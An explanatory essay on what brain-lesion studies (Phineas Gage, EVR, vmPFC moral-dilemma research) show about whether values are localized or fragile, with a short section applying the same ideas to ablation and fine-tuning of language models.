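# What brain injury shows about how localized and fragile values are, in people and in AI systems

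## Brain lesions, language models and the terms used for both

Damage to a small part of the brain can change how a person treats other people while leaving intelligence, memory and language much as they were. Doctors have described such patients since the nineteenth century, most often after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, behind and above the eyes. More recently, researchers have started to ask a related question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training gives these models dispositions that look something like values. An engineer can damage a model on purpose, and far more precisely than a stroke damages a brain.

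A typical patient is a careful man of thirty-five, with a job, savings and a long marriage, who has an operation to remove a brain tumour. Afterwards he does as well as ever on intelligence tests. His moral judgment (what he says is right or wrong) is still ordinary, and he gives the usual answer when asked whether it is all right to let down people who rely on him. But his moral conduct (what he does) no longer matches his answers. He becomes unreliable at work and loses his job, he sinks his money into a venture that his family warned him against, and his marriage ends. Schneider and Koenigs, in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, recount a case much like this one, of a man known in the literature as EVR. The researchers who studied him used the term "acquired sociopathy" for antisocial or callous conduct that begins after brain damage in a person who did not show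 it before.

How localized values are is a separate question from how fragile they are. Values are localized if they depend on a small part of a brain or network, and fragile if a small disturbance is likely to change them. Concluding that the man's values were located in the piece of brain he lost confuses the two questions, whose answers can differ. Breathing depends on a few small clusters of cells in the brainstem, but most people breathe without a break for eighty years because those cells are rarely disturbed. Attention draws on regions all over the brain, yet one night without sleep is enough to dull it.

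A spread-out function can also withstand a lot of damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, a review of brain-mapping methods, describes what neuroscientists call degeneracy, in which different brain systems can produce the same behaviour. A person may therefore lose one of those systems and still produce the behaviour.

The difference between localized and fragile values matters in practice for a language model. Suppose a company has trained a model to refuse to help with weapons. If that disposition is localized, someone might find and remove the component it depends on. If it is fragile, ordinary further training might gradually erase it without anybody intending to.

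### What a lesion study can show

A lesion is an area of damaged or missing brain tissue. Researchers cannot ethically create lesions in healthy volunteers, so they study damage from illness and accidents, which they can't control. Schneider and Koenigs describe the common causes of lesions in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Some patients have had surgery for tumours growing from the base of the skull. Their lesions are stable and often affect both sides of the brain, but the tumour grew slowly, so the brain had time to adapt. A stroke causes sudden damage, but a stroke in the artery that supplies the vmPFC usually harms only one side. When an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) bursts nearby, the damage may be diffuse, and the metal clip used to close it can spoil later scans. A blow to the head tends to tear nerve fibres across much of the brain, so the vmPFC lesion may not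 explain the patient's behaviour at all. Researchers often group these patients together anyway. One comparison found no difference between several causes of frontal damage on standard tests of frontal-lobe function, but other studies did find differences.

Lesions also follow the blood supply. A blocked artery starves the tissue it feeds, whatever functions that tissue serves. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that if two regions are always damaged together, no lesion study can separate what they do.

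Patients with vmPFC damage need to be compared with patients who have damage elsewhere in the brain, as well as with healthy people of the same age and education. Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, explains that a difference from healthy people might come from having any brain injury, or from the medication and upheaval that go with serious illness. A comparison group with damage elsewhere controls for much of this. If those patients behave normally and the vmPFC patients do not, the site of the damage becomes the likelier explanation.

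The choice of patients can bias lesion studies. Impulsive people probably get into more accidents, so a group of accident victims may have been impulsive before their frontal lobes were damaged. Researchers can also mislead themselves by recruiting patients who have both the lesion and the symptom of interest, because this leaves out people with the same lesion and no symptom. Both problems matter more for social behaviour than for paralysis, because healthy people do not become paralysed on one side by chance, whereas many people with intact brains are unreliable and go bankrupt.

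Researchers accept these difficulties because lesions can help show whether a decision depends on a particular brain region, which a scan cannot do. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the most common kind of scan in this research, detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of nerve cells. Fellows gives the example of a gambler deciding how much to stake at blackjack. The gambler is estimating odds, remembering recent losses and perhaps rehearsing how to explain them at home, all with a pounding heart. A region that becomes more active may be helping to make the decision or driving the heartbeat, but the scan shows only that the activity and the decision occur together. Researchers can help distinguish these possibilities by checking whether patients who have lost the region show changes in their betting, their heartbeat or both.

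In principle, scientists could instead disrupt a healthy brain briefly with magnetic or electrical stimulation. But *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) notes that these methods mostly reach the brain's outer surface, which makes the vmPFC difficult to target.

A lesion study can show that a region is necessary for an ability, while a scan shows only that the region is active. However, *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* explains that even if damage to one region is enough to impair an ability, damage elsewhere might impair it just as badly. Someone tested years after a stroke has also had time to compensate, so a remaining deficit suggests that the rest of the brain could not take over the damaged region's work.

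The method also detects a function that depends on one small area much more easily than one that depends on several. Researchers now often divide the brain image into tiny cubes and test, for each cube, whether patients with damage there do worse than patients without it. According to Moore and colleagues, when an ability relies on several separate regions, each patient who fails because of damage in one region counts as evidence against all the others. Detecting such an ability takes a very large sample, so a failure to find a critical area is weak evidence that none exists.

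### Dissociations

A dissociation occurs when damage impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, damage at one site impairs ability A and spares ability B, while damage at another site does the reverse.

A young police cadet, MS, lost his colour vision after a brain infection. Zihl and Heywood, in *The contribution of single case studies to the neuroscience of vision*, report that his error score was 1,245 on a test in which people arrange coloured chips in order of hue. Random shuffling produces about the same score, and the average in a review of 46 people with the same disorder was 582. But MS could still see movement. He could even say which way a striped pattern was drifting when the stripes differed only in colours that he could not tell apart.

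LM, a woman in her forties with damage further up and towards the side of the brain, had the reverse problem. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and people in the street seemed to jump from one place to another. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015) reports that her colour vision was normal on formal testing.

Both patients are needed because MS's case alone could mean that telling colours apart is simply harder than seeing movement, and that a damaged visual system fails at the harder task first. LM's case rules this out, since she could tell colours apart but failed at seeing movement. The comparison is imperfect because MS also has trouble recognising objects and has lost the left half of his visual field. Clean cases are rare, because lesions are seldom confined to the area a scientist wants to study.

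The sceptic's argument also applies to the man with the tumour. He passes intelligence tests but fails at daily life, which is a single dissociation, and perhaps decent conduct is just the harder task. The tests are short and structured, and an examiner explains what to do, whereas a job and a marriage go on for years with less structure and no one giving instructions.

### Why necessary does not mean stored

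A radio needs its power cable to play music, so cutting the cable stops the music even though the cable contains none.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the lesion method to a machine that engineers understand completely, the chip in an early Atari games console. They removed its transistors one at a time in a simulation and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others stopped only one game. Transistors carry out tiny generic steps, such as part of an addition, and one game happened to need a step that the others could do without. It would therefore be absurd to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the usual logic of lesion studies would suggest. The lesion results correctly showed which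 games needed a transistor, but very little about what it was for.

Some nerve fibres run right past the vmPFC, and research on monkeys suggests that cutting such fibres can cause deficits of its own. The monkeys had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes, which overlaps with the vmPFC. When surgeons removed this tissue by suction, the animals did badly at switching their choices when the rewards switched, reaching for food past a fake snake, and avoiding a food whose value had dropped. When a toxin killed the local cells but spared the fibres passing through, the animals had trouble only with avoiding the devalued food.

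Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, tested whether removing this tissue by suction also cuts fibres that pass through the area. They removed it on one side of the brain in three macaques. On that side, they found fewer fibres carrying the chemical messenger acetylcholine to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a neighbouring region on the brain's inner surface. They did not test behaviour in these animals, so nobody has yet shown that the lost fibres caused the two extra deficits. But the fibres follow a similar route in humans, and a tumour operation, a stroke or a burst aneurysm could cut them, so a patient whose scan shows damage in one region may also have lost the use of another.

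*Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* warns that finding the lesion on a scan is not the same as finding the lost function, because regions that used to receive signals from the lost tissue can become underactive or overactive even when no fibres are cut. One response is lesion network mapping, which looks up the regions that a damaged site normally connects to. A function is localized, then, if it depends on a small part of the brain, whether or not that part stores anything.

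### Where the regions lie

The vmPFC has no agreed border. Lesion researchers usually use the name for the lower half of the frontal lobes' inner surfaces, where the two hemispheres face each other, and the inner strip of the lobes' underside. Researchers who work with scans often use it for a smaller patch. Studies of "the vmPFC" may therefore concern somewhat different tissue, and patients in the same study may have lost different parts of it.

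The amygdala is an almond-shaped cluster of cells deep inside each temporal lobe, roughly inward from the temple. It helps people and animals learn which things are threatening or rewarding, and it has dense connections with the vmPFC. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lies on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, behind the upper part of the forehead. People need it for working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind and use it, as when adding up a bill. Patients with damage there are a useful comparison group for patients with vmPFC damage, because they also have frontal lobe damage, but in a part with different functions.

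### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. What it has learned is stored as numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from its weights and its input text. Very roughly, weights correspond to the strengths of the connections between nerve cells, and activations to the cells' firing at a given moment.

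The computation runs through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", a head might move information about "dog" forward to "was", so that the verb comes out singular. Each layer contains many heads that work in parallel.

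A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers often look for a direction in that space that tracks some property. For kindness, they can run the model on many sentences about kind acts and many about cruel ones, and average the activations for each set. They then subtract the cruel average from the kind one and scale the result to length one to get a direction, v. For any new list of activations h, the dot product v · h (the sum of the products of matching entries) is a single number, which should be higher for text about kind acts than for text about cruel ones.

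Like a brain scan, this shows that kindness and a pattern of activity occur together, but the model might not use the pattern. To find out whether it does, researchers use ablation, which means removing or silencing a component to see what changes. They can set an attention head's output to zero, or erase a direction v by replacing h with h − (v · h)v, which removes the part of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

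Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion, and in most ways a better experiment. The researcher chooses which component to remove, can put it back afterwards, and can compare the altered model with an intact copy, so its earlier behavior is not in doubt. But ablation alone still can't show whether a component stores information or only passes it along. An attention head that only passes information along can be necessary for a model's moral judgments without storing any part of them. Complete access to the system doesn't remove this problem. Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to the microprocessor they studied, and disabling its transistors one at a time did not reveal what each one did.

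Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, has no good counterpart in lesion research because it adjusts weights, often a great many of them slightly, rather than removing anything. Companies routinely use it to adapt models to new jobs. A value would be fragile without being localized if it survived the ablation of any single component but was lost after a few hours of fine-tuning, which might happen.

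## The first cases and what the damage left intact

The idea that brain damage can impair a person's conduct but spare the intellect comes largely from two patients: Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an explosion in 1848, and EVR, an accountant whom two researchers described in 1985. Gage is much more famous, but the evidence about him is thin and some of it counts against the idea.

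### Phineas Gage

On 13 September 1848 Gage, aged twenty-five, was packing blasting powder into a hole in the rock near Cavendish, Vermont, when the powder exploded. His tamping iron, a pointed rod over a metre long and weighing about six kilograms, entered below his left cheekbone and came out at the top of his head. He spoke within minutes. The fullest account is *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* (1868) by John Harlow, the country doctor who treated him. It describes weeks of delirium and infection, during which Gage's friends had a coffin ready. By the following April Gage was well enough to ask for his old job.

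Gage's employers had thought him their most capable foreman, but they refused to take him back because the change in his mind seemed to them too great. Harlow found him fitful and irreverent, with little deference towards other men and no patience for advice he did not want to hear. Gage had begun to swear grossly, and he kept making plans and dropping them for new ones. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". The psychologist and historian Macmillan (2008) points out in *Phineas Gage* that Harlow's summary of the change runs to fewer than 200 words, and that only four primary sources on Gage exist.

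Later writers filled gaps in the record of Gage's life. Macmillan's composite of modern accounts portrays him as a violent drunk who couldn't hold a job and drifted around fairgrounds showing off his injury. Harlow's report, however, includes his mother's account that he entertained his nephews and nieces with invented adventures and grew very fond of children, horses and dogs. The British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don’t tell you about Phineas Gage* reports that the psychologist Richard Griggs checked 23 recent textbooks and found distortions or omissions in most of them.

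The claim that Gage's intellect was intact is also a later addition. Harlow called him a child in intellectual capacity and judged his faculties "decidedly impaired, but not totally lost", yet *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) still describes him as having no impairment of intelligence. Intelligence tests did not exist when Gage was injured, and the anecdotes conflict. Two months after the accident, he went shopping and counted out his money as accurately as ever, though he did not seem to care much about the price. But in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, Loring and Meador (2006) quote an earlier report by Harlow that Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles.

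For two decades, doctors cited Gage as proof that a man could lose a good deal of his brain without any mental change. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon, had examined him and pronounced him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Loring and Meador note that 11 of the 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868 relied on Bigelow. Macmillan suspects that Bigelow meant only that Gage's muscles and senses worked.

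Nobody knows exactly what tissue Gage lost, because there was no autopsy. A 1994 reconstruction by Hanna Damasio and colleagues, using a skull reshaped to match Gage's measurements, put the damage on both sides of the frontal lobes. Ratiu and Talos scanned the real skull ten years later and concluded that the iron had damaged only the left side. If they are right, Gage did not have the two-sided vmPFC damage of the modern patients writers usually compare with him.

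### Gage's later working life

Harlow also recorded that Gage worked in a livery stable for about eighteen months and then spent years in Chile looking after horses and driving a six-horse coach. Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena researched what that work involved, and Macmillan reports their findings in the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation*. According to an 1860 advertisement, the coach left Valparaíso at four in the morning and took thirteen hours to cover the 110 miles to Santiago. Macmillan infers from this that Gage had to see to the horses beforehand, load the luggage, collect fares, give change and keep the passengers happy, in a country whose language he did not know when he arrived. Harlow put Gage's time in Chile at nearly eight years. Macmillan puts it at about seven, because he dates Gage's departure from Chile earlier, to 1859. A note apparently in Gage's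 hand suggests that he left New England in 1854, two years later than Harlow thought, which would make his stay closer to five years.

Lena also found a witness, Henry Trevitt, a doctor who lived in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859. Trevitt said that he knew Gage well and that Gage had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". This is a single remark, recorded by another doctor, and it concerns Gage's faculties more than his manners. Bigelow had been nearly as positive about Gage just after his employers refused to take him back. Gage's years of steady work are better evidence, because they are very hard to reconcile with the claim that he remained impulsive and unreliable until his death.

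So Gage probably did change, but he was probably not ruined for life. Macmillan argues that a strict daily routine helped him relearn what he had lost. He compares Gage with a woman who suffered severe damage to the underside of both frontal lobes at seventeen and behaved without inhibition for ten years. Then she moved in with a man who wrote out her daily tasks in a fixed order. After two years she could look after herself, shop and do housework, though she remained childish and irritable.

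Alternatively, the routine may have compensated for a deficit that never went away. Gage became restless again in 1860, moving from farm to farm and finding something wrong with each. But this began only after he developed epilepsy, which killed him that May, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### EVR

EVR's case includes scans and test scores. He was a successful accountant of thirty-five when a change in his personality led doctors to find a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, and he lost tissue on the underside and lower inner surface of both lobes. Eslinger and Damasio (1985) reported that the resulting changes in his behaviour had been stable for eight years. They did not see such changes in comparison patients whose damage was higher on the inner surface or on the outer side of the frontal lobes.

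He went back to work after three months. A home-building partnership with a former colleague whom the company had fired then ruined him. Other employers later dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation, and his second marriage, like his first, ended in divorce. Loring and Meador add that he later hoped to marry a socialite fourteen years older than him and was trying to persuade her to back a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

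Small decisions were no easier for EVR. According to the original report, which Messimeris and colleagues quote, choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He would discuss each restaurant's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, then drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still not decide. He spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. He would not throw away dead houseplants, five broken television sets or three bags of empty orange juice cans.

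Yet two years after the operation he scored 120 for verbal intelligence, 108 for non-verbal intelligence and 140 for memory, on scales where the average is 100. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which doctors often use to look for frontal lobe damage. In this test, a person has to work out a sorting rule and then notice when the examiner changes it. One evaluation concluded that his troubles were emotional, had no neurological cause and would respond to psychotherapy. Eslinger and Damasio write that he was even considered a "malingerer" because his measured intelligence was so good.

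### Knowing a rule and applying it

EVR could also say what people ought to do. Loring and Meador describe a question about a psychiatrist who turns away a patient after learning that the patient had once eaten human flesh to survive. EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient's illness, whatever the patient had done.

Saver and Damasio followed this up in 1991 by asking EVR to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, plan the steps towards a social goal, predict from a cartoon what would happen next, and reason about moral dilemmas. He performed normally or better, so the operation had not destroyed his knowledge of how people should behave. He didn't use that knowledge, which suggests that acting on a norm requires more than knowing it. Eslinger and Damasio had already reached a similar conclusion, that EVR could recall normal patterns of social behaviour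 when questioned but did not recall them in real situations.

This is a large conclusion to draw from one man, and *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) criticizes claims of intact social knowledge for resting on single cases or very small samples. The researchers tested 20 patients with vmPFC damage, 9 with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex and 23 healthy people. Most of the patients were Vietnam veterans with shrapnel or missile wounds. The test had 37 items, mostly drawings, in four parts.

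| Part of the test | What the person has to do | Patients with vmPFC damage |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Match a face, gesture or posture to another showing the same feeling | Impaired |
| Missing Cartoons | Pick the panel that completes a social story | Impaired |
| Social Translations | Judge what a phrase means between different people | No reliable difference |
| Cartoon Predictions | Pick what happens next | No reliable difference |

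Healthy people averaged 24.6 and patients with vmPFC damage on both sides averaged 17.8, while guessing would give about 11. Neither the nine patients with damage elsewhere nor the ten with vmPFC damage on only one side differed reliably from healthy people. Because the groups were so small, the study is stronger evidence that vmPFC patients have a problem than that other frontal patients don't.

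The result conflicts less with EVR's than it might seem to. Saver and Damasio gave him Cartoon Predictions, which the larger group also passed, but neither of the two parts that the group failed, so he may have had the same difficulty without anyone noticing. Another patient, a woman with an injury to the same general area, failed both Cartoon Predictions and Social Translations, which lends some support to the complaint about single cases.

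Knowing that a frown goes with a clenched fist is also different from knowing that one shouldn't let people down. A man may know that it is rude to bore a guest and still keep talking because he can't see that the guest is bored. If that is the problem, he has kept the rule but lost some of the information he needs to recognize when it applies. In an interview, the examiner gives him this information in words ("your friend is upset"), so he answers well.

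Misreading people is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, describes patients who tell strangers inappropriately personal things without the usual embarrassment. They may not notice the stranger's discomfort, or they may notice and not mind. A failure to read faces also seems unlikely to explain why someone would keep driving between restaurants all evening.

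### Is acquired sociopathy a form of psychopathy?

In 2000, Barrash and colleagues moved the evidence beyond single cases. They asked people who knew the patients to rate 30 characteristics, both for how severe each problem was and for how much it had changed since the damage. They compared 7 patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 14 with other prefrontal damage and 36 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. All seven in the first group had developed the same syndrome. Their emotions were generally muted but poorly controlled when they did appear. They made bad decisions, especially about other people, had trouble pursuing goals and showed a striking lack of insight into their own condition. The group was small, and the ratings depend on memories of what someone was like years earlier, but a relative's memory is probably more useful here than the patient's own opinion. EVR's scores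 on a standard personality questionnaire, which relies on self-description, were all normal.

The names for this syndrome make it sound more sinister than it is. In 1975 Blumer and Benson introduced the term "pseudopsychopathy" for patients with frontal damage who, as *Pseudopsychopathy* (2006) puts it, lacked adult tact and restraint. The term "acquired sociopathy" came later, with the case of EVR. Psychopathy involves shallow emotion, callousness, impulsiveness and irresponsibility, and emerges in childhood or adolescence without an obvious brain lesion. Barrash and colleagues thought the two conditions might share a cause, since both combine weak emotional responses with poor decisions.

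A later study at the University of Iowa tested the comparison more directly by measuring a wide range of psychopathic traits in patients with vmPFC damage, using reports from the patients and from people who knew them. The patients did not score significantly higher than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere, except that they were more fearless than the healthy group. The reports from people who knew them gave similar results, so the finding does not depend only on self-reports from patients with little insight.

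EVR's history is another reason the label "sociopathy" fits him badly. de Oliveira-Souza et al. quote Eslinger and Damasio's remark that psychopaths "never learn socially acceptable patterns of behavior", whereas EVR had learned them and lived by them for most of his life. (People injured in infancy may never have had that chance.) Loring and Meador describe his manners and temper as appropriate even after the operation. Most of the harm he did was to himself, and his behavior can be explained without supposing that he stopped caring about right and wrong.

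### What "intact intellect" covers

In studies of these patients, "intact intellect" usually means normal scores on tests of vocabulary, memory, attention, puzzles and perhaps card sorting. Even severe brain damage does not always lower these scores. Loring and Meador describe K.M., a man of twenty-seven with severe epilepsy from an old head injury, from whom a surgeon removed about a third of the frontal lobes on both sides. Two months later his intelligence score had risen from 83 to 94. The second test was a different version, so the gain may not be real, but his score certainly had not collapsed. His conduct also improved. He had been violent and destructive since the injury, but after the operation his relatives called him his "old self", perhaps because the surgeon had removed damaged tissue that was disturbing the healthy tissue around it.

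Researchers therefore built tests that leave more for the patient to organise. In the multiple errands test, people go to a real shopping centre with a list of errands and rules to follow. Schneider and Koenigs report that three patients with frontal damage did the errands inefficiently and broke the rules, and that a later study linked these failures to the vmPFC in particular. Patients with vmPFC damage also struggle to draw up a workable savings plan. When looking for an apartment, they take longer than healthy people and come up with fewer suitable options. They also suggest fewer workable answers when asked what to do about an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they can't pay. EVR did well at thinking up such answers when Saver and Damasio tested him, so he may have been unusual in keeping this ability.

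The best-known of these tests is the Iowa Gambling Task. The player draws cards that bring wins or losses from four decks. Two decks bring large wins and even larger losses, and the other two bring small wins and smaller losses. The results are too hard to count exactly, but healthy people gradually move to the safer decks, and their palms begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad one. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing the bad decks and do not sweat in anticipation.

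Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can also do badly at the task, but Schneider and Koenigs think the reasons differ. Dorsolateral damage seems to weaken general abilities such as working memory, while vmPFC damage makes it harder to work out what each deck is worth.

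## How moral judgment changes after damage

EVR gave ordinary answers when researchers questioned him about right and wrong. But people can answer many moral questions from memory. Dilemmas in which two accepted rules conflict are a harder test. For example, killing one person to save five breaks the rule against killing but follows the rule that it is better to save more lives. Philosophers call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the action with the best overall result, and deontological if it rejects an action as wrong regardless of the result.

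### The 2007 dilemma study

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave dilemmas of this kind to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain. Two had lost the tissue in tumour surgery as adults, and four after an aneurysm burst. The researchers compared them with 12 patients who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people.

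The six patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143, but their emotional responses were abnormal. Disturbing or erotic pictures make most people's palms sweat slightly, and this response was impaired in all six. A psychologist who did not know what the researchers expected rated each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt, using interviews and reports from relatives. All three were severely impaired in five of the six patients.

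Each participant read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, in which the harm is indirect, and 21 were "personal" ones, in which it is direct. Ten other healthy people rated how emotional the proposed actions were from 1 to 7. Actions in the personal dilemmas averaged 5.9, and those in the impersonal dilemmas averaged 3.0.

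In one impersonal dilemma, a runaway railway car is heading for five people, and you can turn it towards one person instead. The vmPFC patients answered dilemmas like this much as everyone else did.

The researchers split the personal dilemmas into two sets. Eight were "low-conflict", meaning that the comparison groups agreed on them almost unanimously. In one, the only reason to abandon your baby is to avoid the burden of caring for it. All six patients said no to all eight.

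Healthy people disagreed about the remaining 13, the "high-conflict" ones, and took longer to answer them. In one, you have to decide whether to smother your own baby to save a group of people, because its crying would lead soldiers to their hiding place. The vmPFC patients said yes in such cases more often than either comparison group.

The researchers measured the gap with an odds ratio. The odds of a yes are the number of yes answers divided by the number of no answers, so 20 yes answers out of 100 give odds of 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. On the high-conflict dilemmas, it was 4.70 for the vmPFC patients against healthy people, and 5.38 against the other patients. If healthy people said yes 20 times out of 100, a ratio of 4.70 would raise the patients' odds to 1.175, or about 54 yes answers out of 100, so a yes would be more likely but not 4.70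 times as likely. If healthy people split evenly, the patients would say yes about 82 times out of 100.

The study had only six vmPFC patients, so if one of them had answered a dilemma differently, the group's share of yes answers to it would have moved by 17 percentage points. The difference from healthy people only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. On each of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas, a larger share of the vmPFC patients than of healthy people said yes, but the same six patients answered all of them, so the 13 results are not independent.

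The researchers chose comparison patients with no damage to other regions they thought important for emotion, including the amygdala. The study therefore can't show that the vmPFC matters more than those regions do.

### Rules without the feeling that settles a conflict

Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still know explicit rules, such as not hurting people and doing the most good overall, but lack the emotional response that normally settles a conflict between them. Only the first rule bears on abandoning a baby for convenience, so the patients refuse like everyone else. Turning the railway car provokes relatively little emotion in anyone, so losing the emotion makes little difference. Smothering a baby to save more people brings the two rules into conflict. The horror that leads many healthy people to refuse is weak or missing in the patients, so they more often choose to save more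 lives.

Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, doubted that the dilemmas measured utilitarian judgment. The 2007 study had sorted the personal dilemmas by how healthy people responded to them, without checking their content. Kahane and Shackel had five professional philosophers classify the dilemmas by content. The philosophers found a clear choice between utilitarian and non-utilitarian options in only 8 of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas. They also found such a choice in two of the low-conflict dilemmas, where the patients had answered normally.

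In their published reply, Koenigs and colleagues reanalysed their data using the philosophers' categories. In the 15 scenarios with a genuine utilitarian option, the vmPFC patients chose it 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for the other patients. In nine scenarios that set duty against self-interest, the vmPFC patients chose the selfish action 6% of the time, compared with 2% for healthy people and 10% for the other patients. This answers the objection about categories. Because healthy people also gave the utilitarian answer about half the time, that answer from any one patient is not a sign of damage.

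Another of Kahane and Shackel's objections is harder to answer. The patients' choices in high-conflict dilemmas go against the rule not to harm people, which is a very explicit and familiar rule. Someone who relied only on explicit rules might equally refuse to smother the baby. The explanation therefore works only if saving more lives counts for more than the rule against killing once the emotion is gone, and the study did not test this.

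### Other patients and a test of the emotional explanation

A separate group in Italy, Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), found much the same pattern in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, which tested seven vmPFC patients and 12 healthy people. The patients accepted personal violations more readily, but their answers to impersonal and non-moral dilemmas were normal. They also accepted the violations faster, which suggests they felt less reluctance, since overcoming a strong reluctance would probably take longer. The study had no patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, so on its own it cannot rule out a general effect of brain injury.

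*Harming kin to save strangers* (Thomas, Croft and Tranel, 2011) tested whether physical contact with the victim was what mattered in these dilemmas. It included some in which the harm is indirect but still terrible, such as bringing harm to a relative to save a group of strangers. The vmPFC patients again gave more utilitarian answers than healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, whether the harm was direct or indirect, and whether the dilemma concerned the participant or somebody else. So their normal answers about the railway car probably have more to do with how little feeling that dilemma provokes than with the distance from the victim.

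None of this shows that a missing emotion causes the change. In their reply to Kahane and Shackel, Koenigs and colleagues said the missing evidence was a record of people's bodily responses while they considered the dilemmas. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) collected that evidence in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger responses were less inclined to endorse harm, and vmPFC patients showed no such responses before endorsing it.

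The emotional explanation predicts this result, which is the best direct evidence for it. But a lesion could weaken the sweating and change the judgment separately, so the causal link is still partly an inference.

### Failed attempts to do harm

Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, turned to more everyday cases, in which nobody has to choose between lives. Nine vmPFC patients, seven patients with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people rated other people's actions from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The scenarios varied what a person believed and what actually happened. Suppose that a woman puts some white powder in a friend's coffee:

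| She thinks it is | It really is | What happens | vmPFC patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Sugar | No harm | Normal |
| Sugar | Poison | Accidental harm | Normal |
| Poison | Poison | Successful attempt | Normal |
| Poison | Sugar | Failed attempt | More lenient than both comparison groups |

All nine patients rated failed attempts to harm someone as more permissible than accidental harm. Healthy adults usually judge the failed attempts more harshly, although the comparison groups in this study were too small to show that difference reliably.

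The patients still took intentions into account to some extent, judging a deliberate poisoning more harshly than an accidental one and a failed attempt more harshly than a harmless act. Young and colleagues think that vmPFC patients have trouble responding emotionally to anything they have to infer or imagine, but respond fairly normally to actual outcomes. If the friend drinks the coffee and feels fine, the only thing to react to is the would-be poisoner's intention, which has to be inferred. General mental difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because failed attempts did not take any group longer to judge.

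This study and the 2007 one share several researchers and may share some patients. A later comparison with people injured in childhood also reuses the 2007 group, so this research covers fewer separate patients than the number of papers suggests. That makes results from other research groups more valuable. Baez and colleagues found the same leniency towards attempted harm in eight patients with prefrontal damage, as summarised in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026).

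Another Italian study found that vmPFC damage also changes how people decide what counts as intentional. Suppose the head of a company starts a programme purely for profit, and it harms the environment as a side effect. Most people say the head harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead, they are less likely to call the help intentional. Psychologists call this difference the Knobe effect.

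In *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect* (2025), Starita, Degni and colleagues asked 11 patients with vmPFC damage and 23 healthy people to rate how intentional harmful and helpful side effects were, from 0 to 10. Healthy people gave harmful side effects an average of 8.69 and helpful ones 6.18. The patients gave them 6.98 and 6.25, a difference too small to be reliable. The patients could tell good outcomes from bad ones, but their emotional responses were blunted.

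In this case the damage arguably made people's judgments more consistent, because the character's intention is the same whether the side effect is good or bad. An earlier study found a normal Knobe effect in vmPFC patients, but it used only two scenarios and did not allow graded answers.

### The opposite change after amygdala damage

Damage to part of the amygdala seems to make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save many. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) gave the 2007 scenarios, in Afrikaans, to five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic disorder, and to 11 healthy people from the same area, matched for traits including age, IQ and religion. The disease had left calcium deposits in the patients' basolateral amygdala, one of the amygdala's main subdivisions, on both sides of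 the brain, but spared the rest of the amygdala.

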